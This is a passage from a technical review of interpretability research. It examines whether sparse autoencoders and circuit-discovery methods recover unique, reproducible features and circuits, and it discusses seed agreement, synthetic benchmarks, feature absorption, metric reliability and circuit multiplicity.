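‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.6, the codes differ by at most about 3.2ε. As δ approaches 1, the bound stops being useful.

### One dictionary, several codes

As the example of (3, 3) shows, two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still disagree about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version by constructing a highly redundant dictionary. For any SAE that uses it, another SAE with the same dictionary but a different encoder reconstructs the data just as well and activates different directions on some inputs. They deliberately chose an extreme case, in which all the dictionary's directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs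 have the same flaw. But it does mean that a benchmark can't establish that two SAEs' codes agree by comparing their dictionaries. Codes matter because researchers read them to learn which concepts a network used on a particular input.

Nobody can check the restricted isometry property directly for an SAE of realistic size. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ sets of 80 directions to test. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that covers only combinations that occur. It pools the active directions of two random inputs and requires the inequality to hold for that pool.

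They prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet this condition and reconstruct every input accurately. The active sets also have to vary enough that each direction is the only one that some pair of sets has in common, and the weights have to vary within each set. The proof resembles the argument about planes. It matches the subspaces of one SAE with those of the other, then finds individual directions where subspaces cross. (The original assumption about varied weights was too weak, which Nelson and colleagues discovered and repaired while formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.)

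Current SAEs are far too inaccurate for this theorem to apply. For inputs of length 1 and 40 active directions, its conditions require every reconstruction error to be shorter than about 0.013, even in the most favourable case. Nelson and colleagues' lowest average squared error on language-model activations was 0.148, which corresponds to a length of nearly 0.4. The theorem shows which properties help SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement between any SAEs now in use.

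Their *identifiable SAE* (iSAE) modifies the standard TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest weights. The iSAE allows negative weights, so the dictionary need not store a direction and its opposite separately, and it penalises departures from the approximate isometry condition. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the usual single-pass encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

Nelson and colleagues trained each version with several random seeds. One dataset was artificial, with 4,096 random directions planted in 768 dimensions, and another came from the language model Pythia-160M. The table shows how well the runs agreed. The dictionary score is the MCC between two runs' directions, and the active-set score is the number of features active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

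| Design | Planted: dictionary | Planted: active sets | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: active sets | Pythia: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative weights | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the planted data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly consistent. The standard design was at a disadvantage there because the planted weights could be positive or negative, and a dictionary of 4,096 entries with only positive weights can't represent both signs of 4,096 directions. The benefit of a better encoder is clearer, because the active-set score rose from 0.487 to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues took the dictionaries from the second row and computed the codes with a slower search algorithm. The dictionaries were already good,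 but the ordinary encoder couldn't make full use of them.

On Pythia, allowing negative weights was the simplest change and produced most of the gain, raising the active-set score from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 shared features out of 40 to 31. The isometry penalty lowered the score, and the multi-step encoder brought it below that of the standard design, despite giving the best reconstruction. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty helped (0.585, against 0.519 for TopK), but the multi-step encoder was again the least consistent. The slower search no longer helped, giving less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder for every design on both models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement is mostly an optimisation problem, with training runs reaching different solutions.

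### How often features reappear

The retraining result from the opening section, that two SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, depends on a strict definition of "shared". For each feature, an SAE has an encoder vector, which detects the feature in an activation, and a decoder vector, which is the dictionary direction used in the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

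By the same rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched features were often easy to interpret. For example, one that appeared in only one of the first two SAEs responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

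Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if any decoder vector in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few were close to that average. Many were *stable* (found in at least 95% of runs), and a smaller group were *unstable* (found in at most 5%). The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for this setup, with 45% or 52% of features stable and 8% or 10% unstable.

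The figures of 30% and 75% are compatible because they come from very different experiments. The Llama dictionary is eight times larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. The Llama activations come from a feedforward network inside one layer, while the GPT-2 activations come from the *residual stream*, the running total passed from layer to layer. Even within GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 22% of features as unstable at layer 4 but 3% at layer 10.

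The matching rule may matter as much as the setting. Requiring one-to-one partners makes little difference, since both papers obtained nearly the same matches without it, but requiring the encoders to agree can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three random seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% met Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoders to agree. The difference was probably smaller in Paulo and Belrose's own SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, but we can't separate the effects of the rule and the setting without applying both rules to both groups of SAEs.

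A control experiment suggests that the agreement isn't simply a by-product of how SAEs work. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still score well, so those scores alone would not have revealed the instability.

### Stable subspaces, unstable directions

In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable features were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

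Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the main directions along which one run's unstable features vary also account well for the unstable features of other runs. The unstable features of different runs seem to occupy the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. That region is large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (for stable features, the figure is about 620). Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal, so the overlap alone is weaker evidence than the phrase "shared subspace" suggests.

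To test whether this mechanism could produce unstable features, they planted 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted directions poorly, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance. This fits the rule about 2k directions, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. When several are active at once, many other combinations could produce the same sum.

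The planted directions could still be partly recovered from the data. If a data point contains only one direction from the plane, subtracting its other seven directions leaves exactly that one. Gerasimov and colleagues selected points on which the SAE used a single unstable feature, subtracted the contribution of the stable features, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres matched the planted directions substantially better than the SAE's own features did. The procedure had to assume the number of directions in the plane, but given that assumption, the data determined more than the SAE had found. Putting the improved directions into the dictionary and retraining the encoder didn't improve the reconstruction, so the training objective apparently didn't favour them over the SAE's own features.

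A benchmark with data like these should score the individual directions and the subspace separately, for the same reason that it helps to report MCC alongside R². A method that finds only the subspace should not get full marks, because the clustering procedure shows that a method could have done better.

### Concepts that curve

Some concepts may have no single correct set of directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously. Activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for years, temperatures and colours form other curved shapes, which the paper calls *manifolds*. The shapes also affect the model's predictions, which changed smoothly when Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the loop from Wednesday to Thursday.

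If the days are points on a circle in a plane, an SAE can *capture* the whole circle with a few directions that span the plane. Two are enough if weights can be negative, with weights cos θ and sin θ for a day at angle θ, and any rotated pair works just as well. If all weights must be positive, we need at least three directions, but these can also be rotated. An SAE can also *tile* the circle with features that each respond to one stretch of it, such as a feature for each day. Another training run might draw the boundaries elsewhere or use more and narrower features. Each of these dictionaries can reproduce the circle, so we can't tell from reconstruction alone which features are right.

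In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. The SAEs they trained on Llama needed many more features to reconstruct a shape than the shape has dimensions, and the features overlapped. When the shape represented calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Any one of these features gives little information about the whole shape.

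Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why SAEs disagree between runs. The argument is plausible, but their main experiments compare different types of SAE rather than repeated runs of one type. It also isn't clear that curved concepts explain the GPT-2 results, because most of the unstable features there responded to word fragments, which don't obviously lie on a continuous scale.

### Data, objective or encoder?

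Features could differ between runs because there is too little data, because the training objective has several equally good solutions, or because the encoder computes poor codes. Two papers from October 2026 help separate these causes.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. As the data increased, the SAEs soon came close to the reference in reconstruction, but agreement on features rose much more slowly. For a variant of TopK on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. A looser measure, which requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner, rose from 67% to 83%. More data seems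 to refine features that the SAEs had already roughly learned.

These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples for another SAE type, and two of them have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights.

More data can't remove the disagreement entirely if the objective has several solutions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same features as both samples grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. More data doesn't make the second condition true. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first, then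 levelled off at about 8%.

Changing the objective has a clearer effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Both explained about 90% of the variance in the activations, but 12% of the TopK features were unstable, compared with 4% of the JumpReLU features. In an older design, which penalises the sum of the weights, fewer than 1% of the features were unstable, but it explained only 83% to 86% of the variance.

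In another experiment, they pooled the features from many runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Ordinary training therefore produces a less reproducible dictionary even though a more reproducible one would fit about as well. During tuning, some of the chosen features drifted towards directions that reappear less often.

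An SAE can achieve greater agreement by discarding features, so greater agreement isn't always an improvement. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large encoder weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The share of surviving features that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the features died. With 40 features active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they didn't test this directly. A benchmark that rewards agreement should also report how many features remain in use.

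In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder by training ordinary SAEs on planted data, freezing the dictionaries, and replacing the weights the encoder computed for each input with weights optimised separately for that input. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 planted directions, this raised the correlation with the planted weights from 0.86 to 0.95. With 9,216 planted directions, the SAE had learned a poor dictionary (an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the truth), and optimising the weights left the correlation at 0.05.

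But they can help an SAE learn a better dictionary if they are available during training. Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, has no encoder and optimises the weights for each input before every update of the dictionary. It also corrects for the sparsity penalty, which makes the weights too small, and helps keep directions that are active together from becoming too similar. On planted data, it recovered the directions and weights almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed.

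On activations from two language models and two image models, separate runs of ConSDL had an average dictionary similarity of 0.84 and an average code correlation of 0.78. These scores are 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six SAE designs, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best design's score on each measure. Optimising the codes therefore improved agreement between codes much more than agreement between dictionaries.

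Removing the encoder isn't enough. On Pythia-160M, the method without its two corrections had a dictionary similarity of only 0.29, and 9,767 of its 12,288 directions were never active. Correcting the weights raised the similarity to 0.84 but left more than 3,000 near-duplicate directions. The complete method scored slightly lower, 0.81, but had no duplicates.

Even ConSDL's runs agreed with each other less on real activations than on planted data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real networks may contain more concepts than the planted data did, that some of those concepts may be much rarer, or that activations may not be sparse sums of directions at all. Rare concepts would require more data. If the sparse model is wrong, better training could still make the runs agree, just as repeated straight-line fits to a curve agree even though the curve isn't straight.

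## What does recovering planted features show?

Planted data lets us check whether an SAE has found the right features. The designer can also make every data point a sum of a few directions, as SAEs assume, so the form of the data can't explain a failure.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature is a random direction, and each data point is a weighted sum of about 34 features, plus a constant. The most common features are active in up to 40% of data points and the rarest in about 0.05%. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, as a "golden retriever" feature would require a "dog" feature, and siblings are never active together. The features also have weak random correlations with one another.

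Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 dictionary entries, or *latents*, because they assume SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They report the share of variance explained, the MCC between the latents' directions and the planted ones, and an F1 score that tests whether latents are active at the right times. For the F1 score, they pair each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which that feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

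They compared five designs. *BatchTopK* is a TopK SAE that keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. A *Matryoshka* SAE is also trained to reconstruct each input from only its first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents, which encourages it to learn general features first. A *matching pursuit* SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. The other two were JumpReLU and the older design that penalises the sum of the weights.

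Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the data poorly, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed it best but scored poorly on both. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, which made their directions overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs choose latents flexibly, which apparently lets them exploit the overlaps instead of finding the features.

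The best F1 any design reached was about 0.88, whereas ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features, but part of the gap may exist because the classifiers had labels. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of the same five designs on this data and measured MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79. A random dictionary would score about 0.15, since that is roughly the cosine similarity between a random direction and the nearest planted one.

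### When there are fewer latents than features

As in the earlier test with missing factors, the MCC averages only over matched pairs, so an SAE that recovered any 4,096 planted features exactly would score 1. Recovering the rarest features would count as much as recovering the most common ones.

The MCC correctly ranks the SAE with 4,096 perfect latents, which would score 1, above one whose latents were each an equal mixture of four features, which would score about 0.5. Comparing every planted feature with its closest latent and averaging over all 16,384 would reverse this ranking, because the first SAE would score only about 0.36 and the second about 0.5.

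When latents are scarce, training can favour latents that mix features. Suppose the data contain p and p + c equally often, where p and c are perpendicular features of length 1, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along p, it reconstructs half of the data perfectly and misses c in the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it about 32 degrees towards c reduces the error to 0.19 but also lowers its cosine similarity with p to 0.85, so the same change that improves reconstruction lowers the benchmark score.

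Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this effect and regard it as the problem to solve. They want methods that recover pure features even with too few latents. That goal is reasonable, but minimising squared error won't achieve it, and even perfect training of these SAEs would not produce an MCC of 1.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty by giving SAEs as many latents as there were features. They planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and set the SAEs to use 20 latents on average.

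When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same kind of data. The data must have contained enough information to find them, so ambiguity can't explain why the other three designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input allows fewer alternative solutions, but they didn't test this.

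They also tried a more realistic version in which some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. In this version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. A method can therefore miss more than half of the features with little effect on reconstruction, even though each missed feature lowers the recovery score by the same amount. The rarest features appear only about three times in a million data points, so the methods may also have missed features because they had too few examples.

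Korznikov and colleagues then tested the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first and Matryoshka last, but Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own comparison, which didn't include plain TopK. The two teams used different recovery scores and training settings. It isn't clear which difference changed Matryoshka's position, so neither ranking is a safe guide yet to which design is better.

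### When the planted answer costs more

Even with enough latents and unlimited data, the training objective can favour a dictionary other than the planted one. Suppose a child feature c appears only with its parent p, so the data contain only p and p + c. Two dictionaries reconstruct these data exactly.

| Data point | Active latents with {p, c} | Active latents with {p, p + c} |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 |
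| p + c | 2 | 1 |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training an SAE to minimise the number of active latents favours it. A penalty on the sum of the weights also favours it. If all directions have length 1, the weights needed to reconstruct p + c sum to 1 + 1 = 2 with the planted dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, with the second.

The benchmark gives the sparser answer a lower score. The direction of p + c has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with c, which lowers the MCC from 1 to 0.85. The latent for p doesn't activate when c is present, so if c is present in half of p's appearances, the latent's recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

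Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this pattern *feature absorption* because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They trained SAEs with four latents on four planted features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them, but when one could appear only with another, the SAE learned the equivalent of {p, p + c}. They also proved that moving gradually from {p, c} to {p, p + c} keeps reconstruction perfect while steadily lowering the penalty on the weights.

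The same thing happens in real language models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and it contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off this second latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed that component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Anyone using a latent like the first one as a detector would miss some cases without warning.

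Whether {p, p + c} is a mistake depends on the data. If p and c always have the same strengths, a designer could have planted p and q = p + c as two features that never occur together, and the data would be identical, so the benchmark should accept either answer. An extra assumption could decide between them. The planted directions in SynthSAEBench are nearly at right angles to one another, while p and p + c are only 45 degrees apart, so a method that could assume near-right angles would have reason to choose {p, c}.

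More varied data can also rule out {p, p + c}. If c sometimes appears alone, {p, p + c} can't reproduce it with positive weights. If the strengths of the two features vary independently, {p, p + c} needs two latents for most points that contain both, as {p, c} does, and it can't reproduce points where c is stronger than p.

But the objective can still pull the SAE away from the planted answer. For a data point with 1.2 units of p and 1 unit of c, the planted dictionary has a total weight of 2.2. The other dictionary uses 0.2 units of p and about 1.41 units of the normalized p + c direction, for a total of about 1.61. Chanin and colleagues found *partial absorption* in such cases. In one test, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, enough to rule out complete absorption, but when both were present, the parent's latent had a value of only 0.67 instead of 1.

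### When one direction replaces several

Absorption of this kind costs nothing in accuracy, so any positive sparsity penalty favours it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a related case in which the SAE has to give up some accuracy to become sparser. Each child feature is a shared direction v plus a smaller direction of its own, αrᵢ. For example, v might represent fruit, and the rᵢ might distinguish apples, bananas and pears. The directions v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. When k children are active, the data point is

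x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

Suppose the objective is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. Using a separate latent for each child reconstructs x perfectly and costs λk. Using only one latent, for v, costs λ but leaves out the individual parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent is therefore at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which is the same as

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

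With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.375. Separate latents have a lower loss than a single latent when λ is 0.3 (0.9 versus 1.05), but the single latent has the lower loss when λ is 0.5 (1.25 versus 1.5). The threshold falls towards α² as more children become active together, because one shared latent then replaces more separate ones.

The formula doesn't cover the example with p and c. When only one child is active, a shared latent saves nothing, and there is no threshold. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their kind of absorption from the kind Chanin and colleagues described.

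The formula also compares only two strategies, which trained SAEs can mix. A direct calculation comparing the two on simulated data put the threshold within about 5% of the prediction in all 30 settings, but this mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the shared direction alongside individual ones. Results for real language-model SAEs are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a negative one. A measure they developed afterwards gave correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers on word families they hadn't used to develop it.

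### Finding the cause of a failure

A benchmark designer can often find out why a recovery score is low by scoring the planted solution under the method's objective. For an SAE, this means fixing the dictionary to the planted directions, training only the encoder, and comparing the loss on new data with that of a normally trained SAE. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, the designer can fill the dictionary with the directions of the most common features.

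If the planted solution has a higher loss than the learned one, the objective favours a different solution, and better optimisation won't recover the planted one. This would happen in the example with one latent, where the errors are 0.5 and 0.19, and in the parent-child example, where the planted dictionary needs an extra latent. If the planted solution has a lower loss, training missed a better answer, because either the optimiser got stuck or there were too few data. If the losses are equal, neither the data nor the objective favours the planted answer, and the benchmark should accept both.

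It is important to train the encoder instead of giving the SAE the correct weights. In the test with 3,200 features, the planted directions with the correct weights would explain all of the variance, while the three designs that failed explained 67%. But an SAE has to compute the weights in a single pass, and 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. If 20 features are active with weight 1, about 40 inactive ones will overlap with the data point at least as much as a typical active feature. An encoder that only measured these overlaps would choose many wrong features even with the right dictionary.

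Because the TopK SAE succeeded, we could run another version of the check by copying its parameters into a BatchTopK SAE, which differs only in how it selects weights, and measuring the loss. If the loss were lower than BatchTopK reached by itself, then BatchTopK's training had failed to find a better solution. If it were higher, the problem would be BatchTopK's objective.

There is already some evidence of poor optimisation. On SynthSAEBench, many latents in Matryoshka SAEs almost never activated when the SAE could use only about 15 at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the auxiliary loss term meant to revive such latents, and fewer stayed inactive and recovery scores improved. They suspect that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

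### From planted data to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failure on their benchmark is informative because the conditions are favourable. When SAEs perform badly on real language models, a common explanation is that the models' features may not be simple directions. The planted features are simple directions, and the SAEs still fail. This is good evidence that overlap, correlation and hierarchy are enough to make SAEs fail.

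SAEs could do better on real models than on planted data. Planted data are simpler in some ways but could be harder in others. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these settings without real values to copy. They estimate that their planted features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If such a model has far fewer features, the benchmark could be too difficult in that respect.

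To show that their results carry over to real models, they point to similar patterns on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for language-model SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also score well there despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs score poorly despite good reconstruction. But this comparison is only as reliable as SAEBench's metrics. Chanin's study tested some of those metrics by applying versions of them to the 35 SAEs trained on planted data, where the true MCC is known.

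*Sparse probing* trains a classifier to detect a concept from a few latents. Its scores rose with the true MCC but didn't distinguish well among the better SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other metrics did much worse. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents can remove a classifier's bias, such as relying on gender to predict someone's profession. Chanin built a perfect SAE from 4,096 planted features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with the true MCC. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether switching off latents harms one classifier without harming related ones. At its standard setting, its correlation with the MCC was about zero. Chanin recommends that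 researchers stop using both metrics.

Sparse probing is also limited, because it uses only the latents' activations and not the dictionary. A good score can show that an SAE detects a concept, but not that it has found the right direction for it. When Chanin shuffled the dictionary directions of a real SAE, so that its latents no longer corresponded to the right directions, the sparse probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857).

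Korznikov and colleagues raise a broader doubt about tests on real models. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept the SAEs' directions close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The BatchTopK versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.88 versus 0.90) and slightly better on editing facts in the model (0.728 versus 0.720). They conclude that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

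That conclusion is fair, but the restricted SAEs could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The editing score fell to about 0.56 when Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, so the test can detect a random dictionary, but it is much less sensitive to a partly learned one.

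They also infer that TopK succeeded on planted data only because the set-up was simple, since restricted TopK SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on the real model. But if these tests can't show that an SAE has found the right features, the similar performance doesn't show that TopK has lost its advantage.

The most reliable metric in Chanin's study was *sae-probes*, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. One could train the same SAE designs on planted and real activations, then check whether MCC on the planted data ranks them in the same order as sae-probes does on the real model. The designs would have to differ substantially, because the SAEBench metrics agreed much less about similar ones. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the metrics broadly agreed on their order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants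 of the same design, the average correlation was only 0.08. Because sae-probes doesn't use the dictionary, even matching rankings would support conclusions only about when latents are active.

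## Is there one correct circuit to recover?

An SAE's features describe what a network represents at one point in its computation. A circuit is supposed to show how the network computes its output from its input, so a circuit benchmark has to score the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves.

In a language model, the parts are usually *attention heads*, which move information between words, and feedforward blocks, which process each word separately. Each part adds its output to the residual stream, where later parts can read it, so any part can have an edge to any later one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in the smallest GPT-2, treating each head's three inputs separately. The *query* and *key* inputs determine which words the head attends to, and the *value* input determines what it copies from them.

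### How to test a circuit

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John".

To test a circuit, researchers keep the messages on its edges and replace all the others. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the message from a different prompt that lacks the relevant clue. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the third kind and measure four things:

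- **Faithfulness** is the average KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 if they are identical.
- **Sufficiency** is the circuit's accuracy on the task when everything else is replaced.
- **Necessity** is the accuracy of the rest of the model when the circuit is replaced, which should be no better than chance. Others use this as a test of *completeness*.
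- **Size** is the share of all edges that the circuit contains.

Sufficiency alone can't single out one circuit if the model has redundant parts. Suppose a network computes the answer along two identical routes, and either route is enough. Each route passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because the network can still use the other route when we remove one, so only the two routes together pass both tests.

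The results also depend on what "keeping" a circuit means. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, we can test every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork with everything else deleted and found 85 that made no errors.

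They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count activations above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND. Either reading is valid as long as the gates assigned to later neurons are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

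Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test each mapping, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input, made the same change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Even after discarding mappings that a broader one already covered, they found 159 that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

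Some of these explanations differ only in name. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, but these use only six different sets of thresholds and so assign only six different patterns of 0s and 1s to the neurons. For example, one interpretation describes the output as "not P" and another as "Q and not P", where P and Q are earlier neurons. In this network Q is always 1 when P is 0, so the two descriptions would disagree only if an experimenter forced both neurons to 0. A benchmark that scored them as different answers would be counting a difference that never appears when the network runs normally. Even so, six different patterns remain for this circuit, which is only one of the network's 59.

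As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

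Méloux and colleagues made the task harder by training networks to compute several logic gates at once. The counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) similarly reports that wider layers and simpler tasks lead to more equivalent circuits in small networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

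These results may exaggerate the problem for larger models. There are only 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, and a subnetwork computes XOR if it gets four answers right. A task with thousands of different inputs would rule out many more candidates, but a larger model also has far more subnetworks to rule out.

Méloux and colleagues moved a step closer to realistic data by training a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the whole network, but they searched its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full task, so the network has at least 3,209 circuits. However, these all share the same unexplained earlier layers, and the experiment provides little evidence about transformers.

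### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. It started with DiscoGP, a method that learns a score lₑ for each edge e. A function σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the method favours keeping the edge. The training objective rewards circuits that contain few edges, can do the task alone, and, when removed, leave the rest of the model unable to do it.

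After finding one circuit, R, they ran the search again with an extra penalty,

λ × (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges in R)/|E|,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reusing an edge from R now has a cost, so the search favours a different circuit if one works equally well.

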